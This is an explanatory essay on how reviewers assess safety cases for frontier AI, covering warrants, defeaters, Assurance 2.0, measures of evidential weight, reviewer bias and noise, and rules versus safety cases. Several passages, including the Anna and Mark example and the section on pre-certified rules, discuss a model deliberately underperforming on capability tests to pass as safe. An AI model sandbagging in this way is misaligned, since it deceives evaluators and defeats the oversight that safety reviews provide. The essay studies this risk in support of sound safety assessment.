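# Reviewer judgment in the assessment of AI safety cases

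## What is a safety case, and what must its reviewer judge?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and, more recently, advanced AI models write safety cases to justify major decisions, such as building, licensing or releasing a system. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case", which includes arguments about security and other critical properties. A reviewer must judge whether the argument holds and whether the evidence is strong enough, and competent reviewers can disagree.

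*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope states which version of the system the argument covers, who may use it and how, and for how long. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, expert opinion, records of procedures) supports the arguments. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. A list of completed tests or a record of good practice is not a safety case, because neither explains why the tests or practices make the system safe enough.

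Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In many other industries, safety still meant following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following rules made companies think hard about their own hazards, and safety cases spread to petrochemicals, rail, defence and eventually self-driving cars. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought them into their safety frameworks.

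Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. They warn of "paper safety", meaning paperwork used to rubber-stamp a system. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in industries that have used safety cases for decades mostly think well of them, but that there is little empirical research on whether they work.

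### From a test score to "safe to deploy"

The simplest argument for an AI system's safety is that it is not capable of serious harm, even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. They expected developers to rely on it first and, as models became more capable, to argue instead that control measures contain the model, that the model behaves well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers say it is safe.

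Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for hacking. Take a hypothetical model that a developer tests on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver uses hacking skills to find a string of text hidden in a target system. The worry is that the model could help a "technical non-expert" attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker. The developer's argument climbs from the test score to the release decision through a series of claims. Each step up needs a warrant, a statement that explains why the lower claim justifies the higher one. (Goemans and colleagues write warrants as "side-claims".) In simplified form the argument runs like this:

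| Claim, starting from the test result | Warrant for the step to the next claim |
| --- | --- |
| The model scored no higher than an apprentice would on the exercises. | The testers drew out everything the model can do. |
| The model cannot do the exercises better than an apprentice. | The exercises and the pass marks match the real task. |
| The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level in attacks on infrastructure. | The developer has examined the easiest ways to do harm, so a model that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. |
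| The model gives attackers no significant help with known kinds of attack. | Monitoring would catch any new kind of attack in time. |
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. | Separate arguments cover the other major risks, and the risks remain acceptable when added together. |
| The model is safe to deploy. | |

Anyone with the test logs can check the score in the top row, but not the conclusion that the system is "safe to deploy." The argument from the score to that conclusion depends entirely on the warrants, and a reviewer can reject any of them.

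A defeater, in safety engineering, is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a warrant or a piece of evidence. The template includes several. Testers under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly. A hostile state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities and train the model to a higher level than the testers achieved. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of scenarios may miss them. Some of the template's warrants have no support. One is the assumption that careless testing and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

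Assurance 2.0 is a demanding method for building and judging arguments of this kind, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby first laid out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In the later version they describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), the lower claims and the warrant must together entail the claim above them. If they support it strongly but do not entail it, the gap may contain a safety flaw. The developer also searches for defeaters and answers them. Any that remain become residual doubts, which someone must openly accept if the case is to stand. Assessors then examine the logic, the probabilities, the search for doubts and the remaining risks. The case must reach "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the remaining doubts are known and no credible new information would change the decision. A person must still judge which doubts are credible. Barrett,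 Fox and colleagues tried the method on the hacking template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in three stages. The developer writes the safety case. A reviewer, inside or outside the company, examines it. Then a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, decides whether to go ahead. A company can do all of this internally, with one team writing, another reviewing and the leadership deciding. One body can also hold two roles. For example, a nuclear regulator that must approve a safety case before it licenses a plant both reviews and decides.

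Combining the two roles can make a disagreement harder to trace. A reviewer who only advises can say that the evidence is weak and leave the board to decide whether to run the risk. A regulator that does both gives a single verdict, so unless it publishes its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it refused because it did not believe the tests or because it believed them and still found the risk too high.

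Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors check the safety case rather than rebuild it, though they may commission their own analyses and issue a "sentencing statement" that justifies the decision. Reviewers therefore work mostly from material that the developer chose and arranged, and it is easier to find fault with what the case includes than to notice what is missing.

### The judgments inside a review

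Two reviewers can agree about most of a safety case and still reach opposite verdicts, because a verdict rolls several judgments into one.

One of the reviewer's tasks is to judge whether the case covers the system that people will actually use, under reasonable assumptions. A case for a model that users reach only through the developer's own interface does not carry over to the same model with its weights published, since nobody can recall copies once they circulate. Scope is harder to judge for general-purpose AI than for a nuclear reactor. Users put the models to open-ended uses, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products run on models that another company may update without notice. The system in use may then no longer be the one the reviewer approved.

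The reviewer must also judge whether the sub-claims, if true, imply the claim above them. In Barrett and colleagues' invented extension of the hacking template, a developer claims that it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. Three sub-claims cover detection (within one day), revision of the safety case, and shutdown (within one day of the safety claim becoming false). These imply the seven-day limit only if each activity starts as soon as the one before it ends. Barrett and colleagues write that condition down as a warrant, so the reviewer has a specific assumption to question. Specialists disagree even about the basic form of such steps. In the original template, Goemans and colleagues attached evidence about monitoring, revision and emergency shutdown directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues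 consider this a mistake in construction, because no argument connects the evidence to the claim.

Reviewers must judge whether evidence is relevant, sound and strong enough, three questions that are easy to confuse. On relevance, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, tell developers to separate claims about what a test measured from claims about what the result means. Barrett and colleagues give an example with a large gap between the two. A hypothetical developer shows that no past attack of a new type caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, and infers that no AI-enabled attack would do so either. The historical record might be accurate and still be a poor guide to AI-enabled attacks. Soundness depends on whether the testers did the work properly, which a reviewer can check by rerunning a selection of the tests.

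Strength, or weight, is how far a piece of evidence should change belief in a claim. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

weight = log [ P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false) ]

Suppose that two reviewers each start at 50% belief that a model is incapable of serious hacking. Both see the same low test score, and both think that an incapable model would score low 95% of the time. The first reviewer trusts the testers and thinks that a capable model would score low only 5% of the time, so her belief rises to 95%. The second suspects that the testers did not try very hard and thinks that a capable model would score low 60% of the time, so his belief rises only to about 61%. Both calculations are correct. They differ only because the reviewers have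 different opinions of the testing, and the formula cannot show which opinion is right. As Barrett and colleagues note, experts have to supply the numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how much weight is enough.

Goemans and colleagues treat whether the remaining risk is acceptable as a normative question, not a factual one. They say someone outside the safety case must answer it, taking the system's benefits into account. Their own top claim is only that the risk is not "unacceptable", because in 2024 they saw no reliable way to check a numerical limit for frontier AI, and they concede that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Other industries leave less room by using two thresholds. Risk above the upper one rules the system out, risk below the lower one needs no further work, and in between the developer must take every reasonable measure to reduce it. Some developers argue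 by comparison instead, for instance that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. Lee and colleagues see a weakness in this for AI, since the people or systems used as the baseline were often never formally certified. Where nobody has set a limit in advance, the reviewer or the decision-maker ends up setting one, knowingly or not.

### Confidence, bias and noise

A reviewer rarely believes a claim completely or not at all. Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true, given the argument and evidence for it. It is easy to confuse with a probability stated inside the claim, and Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to distinguish the two. Suppose a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and her record shows that such predictions fail one time in twenty. She can then say she is 95% confident in the forecast, where the 95% measures the reliability of her forecasting.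 The difference is clearer when the forecast itself contains a probability. She could base a forecast of a 10% chance of rain on a well-tested model or on a glance out of the window, and the forecast based on the model would deserve much more confidence.

Aviation shows why both numbers are needed. Catastrophic failures of a commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testing alone cannot establish this. If a system has run for some number of hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for as long again is only about 50%, so the tests would have to last around 115,000 years. Regulators can certify aircraft because design work and analysis have already given them confidence that the software contains few or no critical faults. With 95% confidence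 of this kind, a failure-free test gives reason to expect a failure-free run about ten times as long. The 95% is the assessor's own confidence, and the claimed one-in-a-billion rate is not credible without it.

A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. It is hard to be confident in a strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk at all, while a more modest claim about the probability of a given amount of damage may warrant more confidence. A decision-maker needs to know both what is being claimed and how much confidence there is in it.

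Judgments of confidence can be wrong because of bias, which is error in a consistent direction, or noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same material. Suppose that the evidence for a claim warrants 70% confidence, and that approval requires 75%. Five reviewers who all say 90% have a bias of 20 points and no noise, and they wrongly approve. Five others say 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. Their average is right, but two of them would approve and three would refuse, so the outcome depends on which reviewer is assigned the case. Averaging their answers would fix this problem, but it would not correct the first group's bias.

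Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer may be trying to show that the system is safe when it should be finding out whether it is. The developer may also be subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that fit existing beliefs, and a reviewer who works from the developer's account can become biased in the same way. To counter bias, Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. Noise needs different remedies, such as several independent opinions or a common scale for rating evidence. However, a common scale can reduce noise while adding bias, since a mistake in the scale biases every reviewer in the same way. Buhl and colleagues expect the review of frontier AI to be more subjective than usual because the technology is new and complex, which makes it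 vulnerable to both bias and noise.

Noise is easier to detect than bias. If several reviewers assess the same safety case without conferring, the spread of their answers reveals the noise, even if nobody knows the right answer. Detecting bias requires an outside standard for the right answer, which is rarely available for a catastrophe that has not happened.

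## Can rules or logic replace the reviewer's judgment?

One response to biased and noisy reviewers is to give them less to decide. A developer could write the argument so strictly that checking it becomes almost mechanical, or a regulator could replace the argument with fixed rules, such as a list of required tests with pass marks. Someone must still judge whether the argument's premises are true or whether the rules are good.

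### Making each step deductive

Many steps in ordinary safety cases are inductive, which means that the sub-claims strongly support the claim above them without guaranteeing it. Assurance 2.0, as described earlier, calls for deductive steps, in which the sub-claims and the warrant together guarantee it. The original paper, *Assurance 2.0*, has an example from software testing, which in plain words runs like this:

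- Sub-claim: The method for judging whether each test result is correct is sound.
- Sub-claim: The test procedure is sound.
- Sub-claim: The software that the team tested is the software that will run.
- Warrant: Nothing else could make the testing process unsound.
- Conclusion: The testing process is sound.

Without the warrant, a reviewer could accept all three sub-claims and still doubt the conclusion, because something missing from the list might have gone wrong. With the warrant, the step has the form

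(warrant AND sub-claims) → conclusion

and anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. A reviewer who rejects the conclusion therefore has to say which premise she rejects, which is a real gain over a general feeling that the testing was inadequate.

Software can check the form of such an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, substituting one claim for another, making a vague claim precise, calculating a value, and attaching evidence. Their tool, Clarissa/ASCE, checks that the steps connect and that every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. It does not interpret the words in the claims, so the argument would still pass these checks if a developer replaced the warrant above with "the testers wore blue shirts". The tool also treats every step as sound until a user attaches a defeater, so an unexamined step looks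 the same as one that reviewers have accepted.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A tool can establish validity, but in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby count a case as sound only when human evaluators attest that each step is satisfactorily justified, that the evidence is weighty enough and that the remaining doubts are negligible.

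The testing example shows how much can depend on one of those human judgments. "Nothing else could make the testing process unsound" may be a reasonable premise for ordinary flight software, which does not try to pass its tests. But Buhl and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems may strategically change their behavior to pass evaluations. In that case, all three sub-claims could be true and the logic flawless, but the conclusion would still be false because the premise is false. A reviewer needs knowledge of AI models, rather than skill in logic, to spot this problem.

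Early in a project, Bloomfield and Rushby let developers fill a gap in the logic with a placeholder warrant, "something missing here", which stays visible until someone replaces it. This is a good way to keep doubts in view, but it does not reduce them. A reviewer who was 80% sure that the sub-claims justified the conclusion will be about 80% sure that the added warrant is true. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, describing the premises of a safety case as "reasonable or plausible", whereas those of a mathematical proof are certain. The conclusion can be no more certain than the premises.

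### From a measurement to a claim about safety

Every branch of the argument eventually reaches evidence, where deduction no longer works because an observation does not entail a claim about safety. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to keep measurements separate from their interpretation. They illustrate the danger of conflating the two with a story from the Second World War.

The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armor where there were no holes, because the air force could count holes only in planes that had come back, so the figures showed where a plane could take damage and survive. The measurements were accurate, but concluding from them that the fuselage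 needed armor most depends on a mistaken, unstated warrant, that the damage on surviving planes resembled the damage that brought planes down. Writing the measurement ("most damaged") apart from the conclusion ("most in need of armor") makes this gap easier to see, though somebody still has to think of the planes that never returned.

A small change to the system can also make good evidence useless. In another example from *Assurance 2.0*, a developer has extensively checked its method for judging test results, but on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed "a little." Bloomfield and Rushby give the earlier check no weight unless the developer can supply more information, because it doesn't show how the method handles the changed requirements. Similarly, when an AI developer cites tests of an earlier version of its model, whether they count as evidence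 depends on how much a reviewer thinks the update matters.

### Two reviewers, one test

Once a reviewer accepts that a piece of evidence is relevant, she has to decide how much it should move her. Her confidence after seeing it is a poor guide. If she was already 95% sure of the claim, she will be about 95% sure after seeing evidence that is worth nothing. Measures of weight try to isolate what the evidence itself contributed. Writing C for the claim and E for the evidence, two of them are

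likelihood ratio = P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Keynes measure = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the measure of weight introduced earlier, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The Keynes measure, which the economist John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1921, compares belief in the claim before and after the evidence, and equals zero if that belief has not changed.

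Suppose that two reviewers, Anna and Mark, are judging the claim that a model lacks some dangerous capability. The model has passed a safety test, meaning that it failed to perform the dangerous task. Both reviewers start at 50%, and both think that a model without the capability would pass 90% of the time. Anna thinks that a dangerous model would pass 30% of the time, because the testers might fail to draw the capability out. Mark suspects that the model underperformed on purpose, and thinks that a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, their new beliefs are

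Anna: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Mark: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%

| | Anna | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a safe model passes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a dangerous model passes | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.125 |
| Belief that the model is safe, after the test | 75% | 53% |
| Keynes measure (base-10 logarithm) | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The test shifted Anna's view a good deal and Mark's hardly at all. The calculation is still useful because it traces their disagreement to a single number, the chance that a dangerous model would pass. If Mark agrees with Anna about how often a dangerous model that tries its best would pass, and assumes that one hiding its ability always passes, then his 0.8 implies that he expects a dangerous model to hide its ability about 71% of the time. Whether that figure is right is a more specific question than whether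 the model is "safe", and the reviewers could look for evidence on it, which the formula cannot supply.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest checking the inputs by asking assessors for their probabilities in more than one form. The Keynes measure should equal log [ P(E | C) / P(E) ], so if a reviewer's answers give two different values, her probabilities are inconsistent. Anna and Mark would both pass this check, because each is consistent with their own answers.

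Setting a threshold for "enough" is no easier. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an expert moves from neutral (50%) to confident (90%), which gives a Keynes measure of 0.26. They call this "rather lukewarm", yet even complete certainty would have raised it only to 0.30. The measure also depends heavily on the starting point. If two colleagues share Anna's likelihood ratio of 3 but start at 10% and 90%, the first ends at 25% with a Keynes measure of 0.40, and the second ends at 96% with a measure of 0.03. If a regulator required a measure of at least 0.3, the evidence would pass for the colleague who still thinks the model is probably dangerous and fail for the one who is nearly sure it is safe.

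The likelihood ratio avoids this oddity, since both colleagues assign the test the same ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, as they want it to be in a safety case, but this helps little with evidence as weak as a single AI safety test. Whichever measure is used, someone still has to choose the threshold. Barrett et al. conclude that practitioners must propose thresholds based on the system and the stakes of the decision.

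Before any weighing, someone also has to decide which doubts to set aside. Barrett and colleagues consider the claim that a developer's monitoring detects every new type of cyberattack within one day. An obvious objection is that attackers sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods without anyone noticing. For illustration, they treat this as a minor doubt about how quickly the monitoring works. Under Assurance 2.0, the reviewer then leaves the doubt out of the weighing and decides separately whether to accept the risk. But the claim is about speed as well as detection, and a reviewer who thought the doubt was major would say that the claim had failed.

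Many practitioners distrust numbers of this kind. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single value. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against numerical estimates in most cases and prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) still relies mainly on the logic of the argument and on active attempts to challenge it, with probability as an additional tool.

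One alternative is to count doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to score an argument by how many of the doubts about it, called defeaters, the developer has resolved, so 8|10 means eight out of ten. No one has to estimate a probability, but the score counts trivial and fatal doubts equally, and a developer could raise it by adding trivial doubts and resolving them. Reviewers can also disagree about whether a doubt has been resolved.

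### Why evidence about AI is hard to weigh

All of this also applies to bridges and aircraft, but several features of AI evidence make the inputs harder to estimate.

AI developers often cannot measure the harm they are worried about, so they measure a proxy. For example, they cannot release a model to criminals and count the victims, so they set a capability threshold and test whether the model crosses it. Buhl and colleagues describe this as an indirect measure of risk. A reviewer then has to estimate how often a dangerous model would look harmless on the proxy, with few real cases to base the estimate on.

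Test results may also fail to carry over to actual use. In Barrett and colleagues' example, a developer successfully rehearses its emergency procedure for taking a model offline and infers that it would do so within a day in a real emergency. The warrant is that the rehearsal was representative. A reviewer might reply that executives facing a large loss of revenue will hesitate in a way that nobody does in a drill. Tests of the model itself may not carry over because users keep finding ways to get more out of it after release. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues add a margin for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software. That margin is a forecast, and reviewers may well disagree about its size.

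Passing another test adds little evidence if the test largely overlaps with an earlier one. Suppose that Anna, now at 75%, learns that the model has passed a second test. If this test is as good as the first and fully independent of it, her belief rises to 90%. If it is nearly a copy, so that a dangerous model that passed the first would pass the second 95% of the time and a safe model 98% of the time, her belief rises only to about 76%. The error from treating near-copies as independent grows with the number of tests. If Anna mistook ten passes on near-copies for ten independent results, she would end up more than 99.99% sure that the model is safe. Mark has even less reason to change his mind after repeated passes, since a model that hid its ability once would presumably do so again on a similar test.

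Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers to look for diverse evidence, meaning evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even given the earlier results. After a series of successful tests, for example, they would rather see an analysis of the program's code than more tests. It takes expertise to judge whether two sources are diverse. Barrett and colleagues imagine a developer that watches for new cyberattacks both in criminal chat groups and in reports shared by corporate security teams. How much one source adds to the other depends on how many attacks appear in only one of them, and the developer would need expert judgment to estimate that.

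In AI, it is also much harder to analyze the code and to gain the confidence in the design that lets regulators certify aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that developers may find no grounds for this confidence in machine-learning systems, which lack the kind of structure that could provide it. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that even developers did not understand how their models work internally. Safety assessments therefore have to rely more on test results in AI than in aviation.

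Finally, other industries have settled in advance how much evidence is enough. Aircraft software developers follow DO-178C and carmakers follow ISO 26262, standards that require more assurance work where the risk is higher. Under DO-178C, developers of more critical software must write both high-level and low-level requirements, while at a less critical level the high-level ones are enough. A reviewer can check whether the developer did the work for the right level instead of deciding for herself how much is enough. The committee that wrote the standard still had to use judgment to decide what each level required, but every reviewer then applies the same decision. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI in 2025, and Feakins and colleagues were still calling for one in 2026.

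### Replacing the argument with rules

If standards make reviewing so much easier, a regulator might go further and replace the argument with a rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that scores above a certain mark on a certain test. In effect, the regulator would accept a set of warrants once, on everyone's behalf, for all the models the rule covers. A rule based on the pass mark in the earlier hacking example would rely on the same warrants as the developer's argument, but no one would have to defend them for each model.

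Buhl and colleagues compare rules with safety cases in detail, and the case for rules is strong. Regulators can enforce rules consistently, because two inspectors who look at the same score will reach the same verdict. This removes most of the noise discussed earlier. Developers get legal certainty and can often show compliance at lower cost, and the regulator can usually verify it cheaply. Rules also tend to be public and fairly short, so outsiders can see what the regulator requires and complain if it doesn't enforce them. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator reviewed it properly.

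The argument for using safety cases instead of rules is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for frontier AI. The systems change quickly, differ from one another, and serve so many purposes that a regulator would struggle to specify adequate precautions. A bad rule could lock in a poor method for years, and a developer that had met it would have no incentive to do better. Developers also know more about their own models than a regulator does, so it makes sense to make them responsible for finding adequate safety measures. Safety cases cost more to prepare and review, but Buhl and colleagues think the cost is bearable because only a few companies, all well funded, develop frontier models.

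Some considerations could favor either rules or reviewer judgment. Rules have loopholes, but a reviewer who has to rely on subjective judgment may accept a weak safety case. Companies can lobby the people who write rules, but a subjective review leaves more room for doing favors. Rules are cheaper to enforce but may cost more to write and update. Buhl and colleagues don't think either approach is better in the abstract. For frontier AI, they favor safety cases, supplemented by rules in areas that experts understand better and perhaps by a few mandatory safeguards.

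However, their main reason for preferring safety cases is also a reason to doubt such cases. If experts are unsure which precautions make a frontier model safe, rules are hard to write, but a reviewer also has little basis for judging a developer's argument that its precautions are sufficient. A safety case still has the advantage that the developer must set out its assumptions, where a reviewer can challenge them, while a rule can conceal how little its writers knew. But this helps only if the reviewer is able to challenge the assumptions and free to reject the case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases for frontier AI until the methods are more robust.

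### Do safety cases give false assurance?

Critics objected to safety cases on similar grounds long before anyone proposed them for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues cite criticisms published in 2011 by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and, separately, by Alan Wassyng and colleagues. As Buhl and colleagues summarize the objection, safety cases provide a false sense of assurance because it is very difficult to produce an adequate one or to review it effectively. On this view, a polished argument can be worse than none, because it may persuade a decision-maker that someone has settled the question. If she saw only test results, she would know that nobody had explained what they show about safety.

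Defenders point out that most practitioners think well of safety cases and that they are a recognized best practice in Britain. The practitioners' opinions are weak evidence, since people who write and review safety cases for a living could share the false sense of assurance that the critics describe. Defenders explain the lack of harder evidence by noting that serious accidents are rare and that no one can run the same nuclear plant twice, once with a safety case and once without. This is a fair explanation, but it applies equally to rules, so it doesn't show that safety cases work better.

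Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases against more recent critics from AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues object that a safety case lets a developer stop testing once it has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man, and point out that the UK Ministry of Defence, whose standards Bowen and colleagues cite, expects developers to keep reassessing military systems until the systems are retired.

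These replies are convincing as an account of good practice in safety engineering, but less convincing as an answer to Leveson and Wassyng. Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases can degenerate into "paper safety", and blame this on people who do them badly. But a reviewer who receives a finished document has to work out whether it came from years of careful engineering or whether someone wrote it in the last month to justify a release. If reviewers can't reliably tell the difference, they can't safely trust the safety case in front of them just because good ones exist.

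### Turning settled judgments into rules

Safety cases could also come first and rules later. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators review safety cases for the most advanced models, learn which practices work, and then turn those practices into precise rules for later models of similar capability. Reviewers would then focus on new problems, while rules would make routine assessments consistent and inexpensive.

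Feakins and colleagues object to a similar proposal by Clymer and colleagues, arguing that hard standards are rigid and static, whereas the argument in a safety case should be fitted to a particular system and revised continually. Yet they also want frontier AI to have something like the integrity levels in ISO 26262, which specify how much risk reduction a system needs, even though engineers have long had reservations about such levels. The two positions are compatible if the standard sets how much work a given level of risk requires and the developer still has to argue that the work succeeded. Their objection would still apply to a rule that fixed the verdict, such as a pass mark that guaranteed approval.

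Assurance 2.0 offers another compromise, the "pre-certified" theory. For example, specialists might work out once why a certain kind of software testing justifies the claim that a program contains no unintended functions. Developers can then cite that theory in many safety cases. Reviewers do not have to re-examine it, but they must still check that it suits the system and that the developer applied it correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend attaching preconditions to such theories, so that a developer finds out early if a theory does not fit.

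Preconditions would matter a great deal in AI. Suppose reviewers have approved many models that could not complete basic hacking exercises, and the regulator then rules that any model that fails these exercises may go on sale without a full safety case. The rule works as long as later models fail because they also lack the skill. If a newer model fails because it recognizes the test and holds back, its score will look the same and the rule will let a dangerous model go on sale. The regulator could add a precondition that the model must have tried its best, but then someone has to judge whether it did, which returns Anna and Mark to their original disagreement. The regulator would also have to notice when a rule no longer fit and replace it in time. Buhl and colleagues give the slowness of changing rules as one reason to prefer safety cases.

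## How much do qualified reviewers disagree?

Anna and Mark are fictional, and the size of their disagreement is made up. Researchers have rarely collected independent judgments of the same safety case from real reviewers. The best direct evidence is a small study from 2006. Other evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, a scoring exercise in AI security, and larger experiments on how reviewers judge scientific papers and medical evidence.

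### Two reviewers, three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two members of their team look for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. The first argued that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. The second argued that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years. The third was a preliminary argument that European airspace as a whole was safe. Each reviewer worked alone, marking every passage he thought was faulty and noting why. The two then compared notes and agreed on a final list. The overlap in the last column can be calculated from the other totals.

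| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list | Found by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Both reviewers found only 8 of the 45 flaws on the final lists. Each missed about 70% of what the other found.

Some of this gap seems to come from how the reviewers counted repeated flaws, but they agree no more closely when repeats are counted once. In the aircraft separation case, the argument repeatedly cited evidence that had little to do with the claim. For example, the claim that the design of flight-crew training was valid rested on four premises, three of which were only that someone had specified parts of the training. Reviewer A flagged the first few repeats of this mistake and then ignored the rest, while reviewer B flagged them all. Counting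 the repeats as one flaw leaves 15 distinct flaws, of which both reviewers flagged only one. Each reviewer also flagged two passages in this case as ambiguous or misleading, but they picked different passages.

The two agreed more in their overall impressions than in their lists. Both thought the radioactive waste case was the most convincing of the three, and both noticed that the whole-airspace argument did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighboring region.

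The low overlap suggests that both reviewers missed other flaws too. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing what share of the next catch carries marks. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer A found half of reviewer B's eight flaws, so by the same reasoning A's ten flaws might be about half of the total. That would make 20 flaws, six of which neither reviewer found. This is a rough guess, and probably a low one, because both reviewers are likely to find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap larger than it would be for subtle ones.

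Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to get a fuller list of faults, not to measure consistency. Both reviewers knew some logic (A knew more), but neither needed expertise in air traffic or nuclear waste, because they were judging the form of the arguments and not the safety of the systems. The study shows that two readers can find very different faults in the same safety case. Because the reviewers gave no verdicts, the study doesn't show whether they would have disagreed about approving the case.

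No published study appears to have measured this overlap for an AI safety case. An external review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers do not want, came fairly close. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two members of the review team divided the branches of the argument between them, checked the logic of every step, and then critiqued each other's work. This is a sensible way to review a long document, but it cannot show how often two reviewers would have reached the same judgment independently.

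### What practitioners report

Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber of the University of Victoria conducted the 19 interviews mentioned earlier and published the results in 2024 as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*. They invited 29 people from their professional networks and tried to cover a range of industries. Of the 25 who were interested, four did not qualify and two were not interviewed. The remaining 19 had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years. Sixteen had reviewed assurance cases and 14 had written them, most often for cars or military systems. One interviewer asked everyone the same prepared questions, then let the conversation develop.

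| What participants reported | Number out of 19 |
| --- | --- |
| Used independent or peer review | 19 |
| Used defeaters | 12 |
| Used checklists | 9 |
| Used a numerical method on a real system | 2 |
| Held a negative view of numerical methods | 13 |
| Named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence | 13 |
| Named subjectivity as a barrier | 9 |

All the participants relied on review, but they used the word for very different activities. Only five described going through the argument step by step and asking whether the premises support each conclusion. They usually contrasted this with reviews that check spelling, notation or style. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating review, reviewers who have to extract the argument from a badly organized document may end up reviewing mainly its presentation. Two reviewers who did this might agree completely without learning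 anything about safety.

One participant's company had produced safety cases for several releases of its product before it first tried using defeaters. It then found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed before, about a dozen of them hard to fix. If this experience is typical, a lack of disagreement among reviewers is no sign that a safety case is sound.

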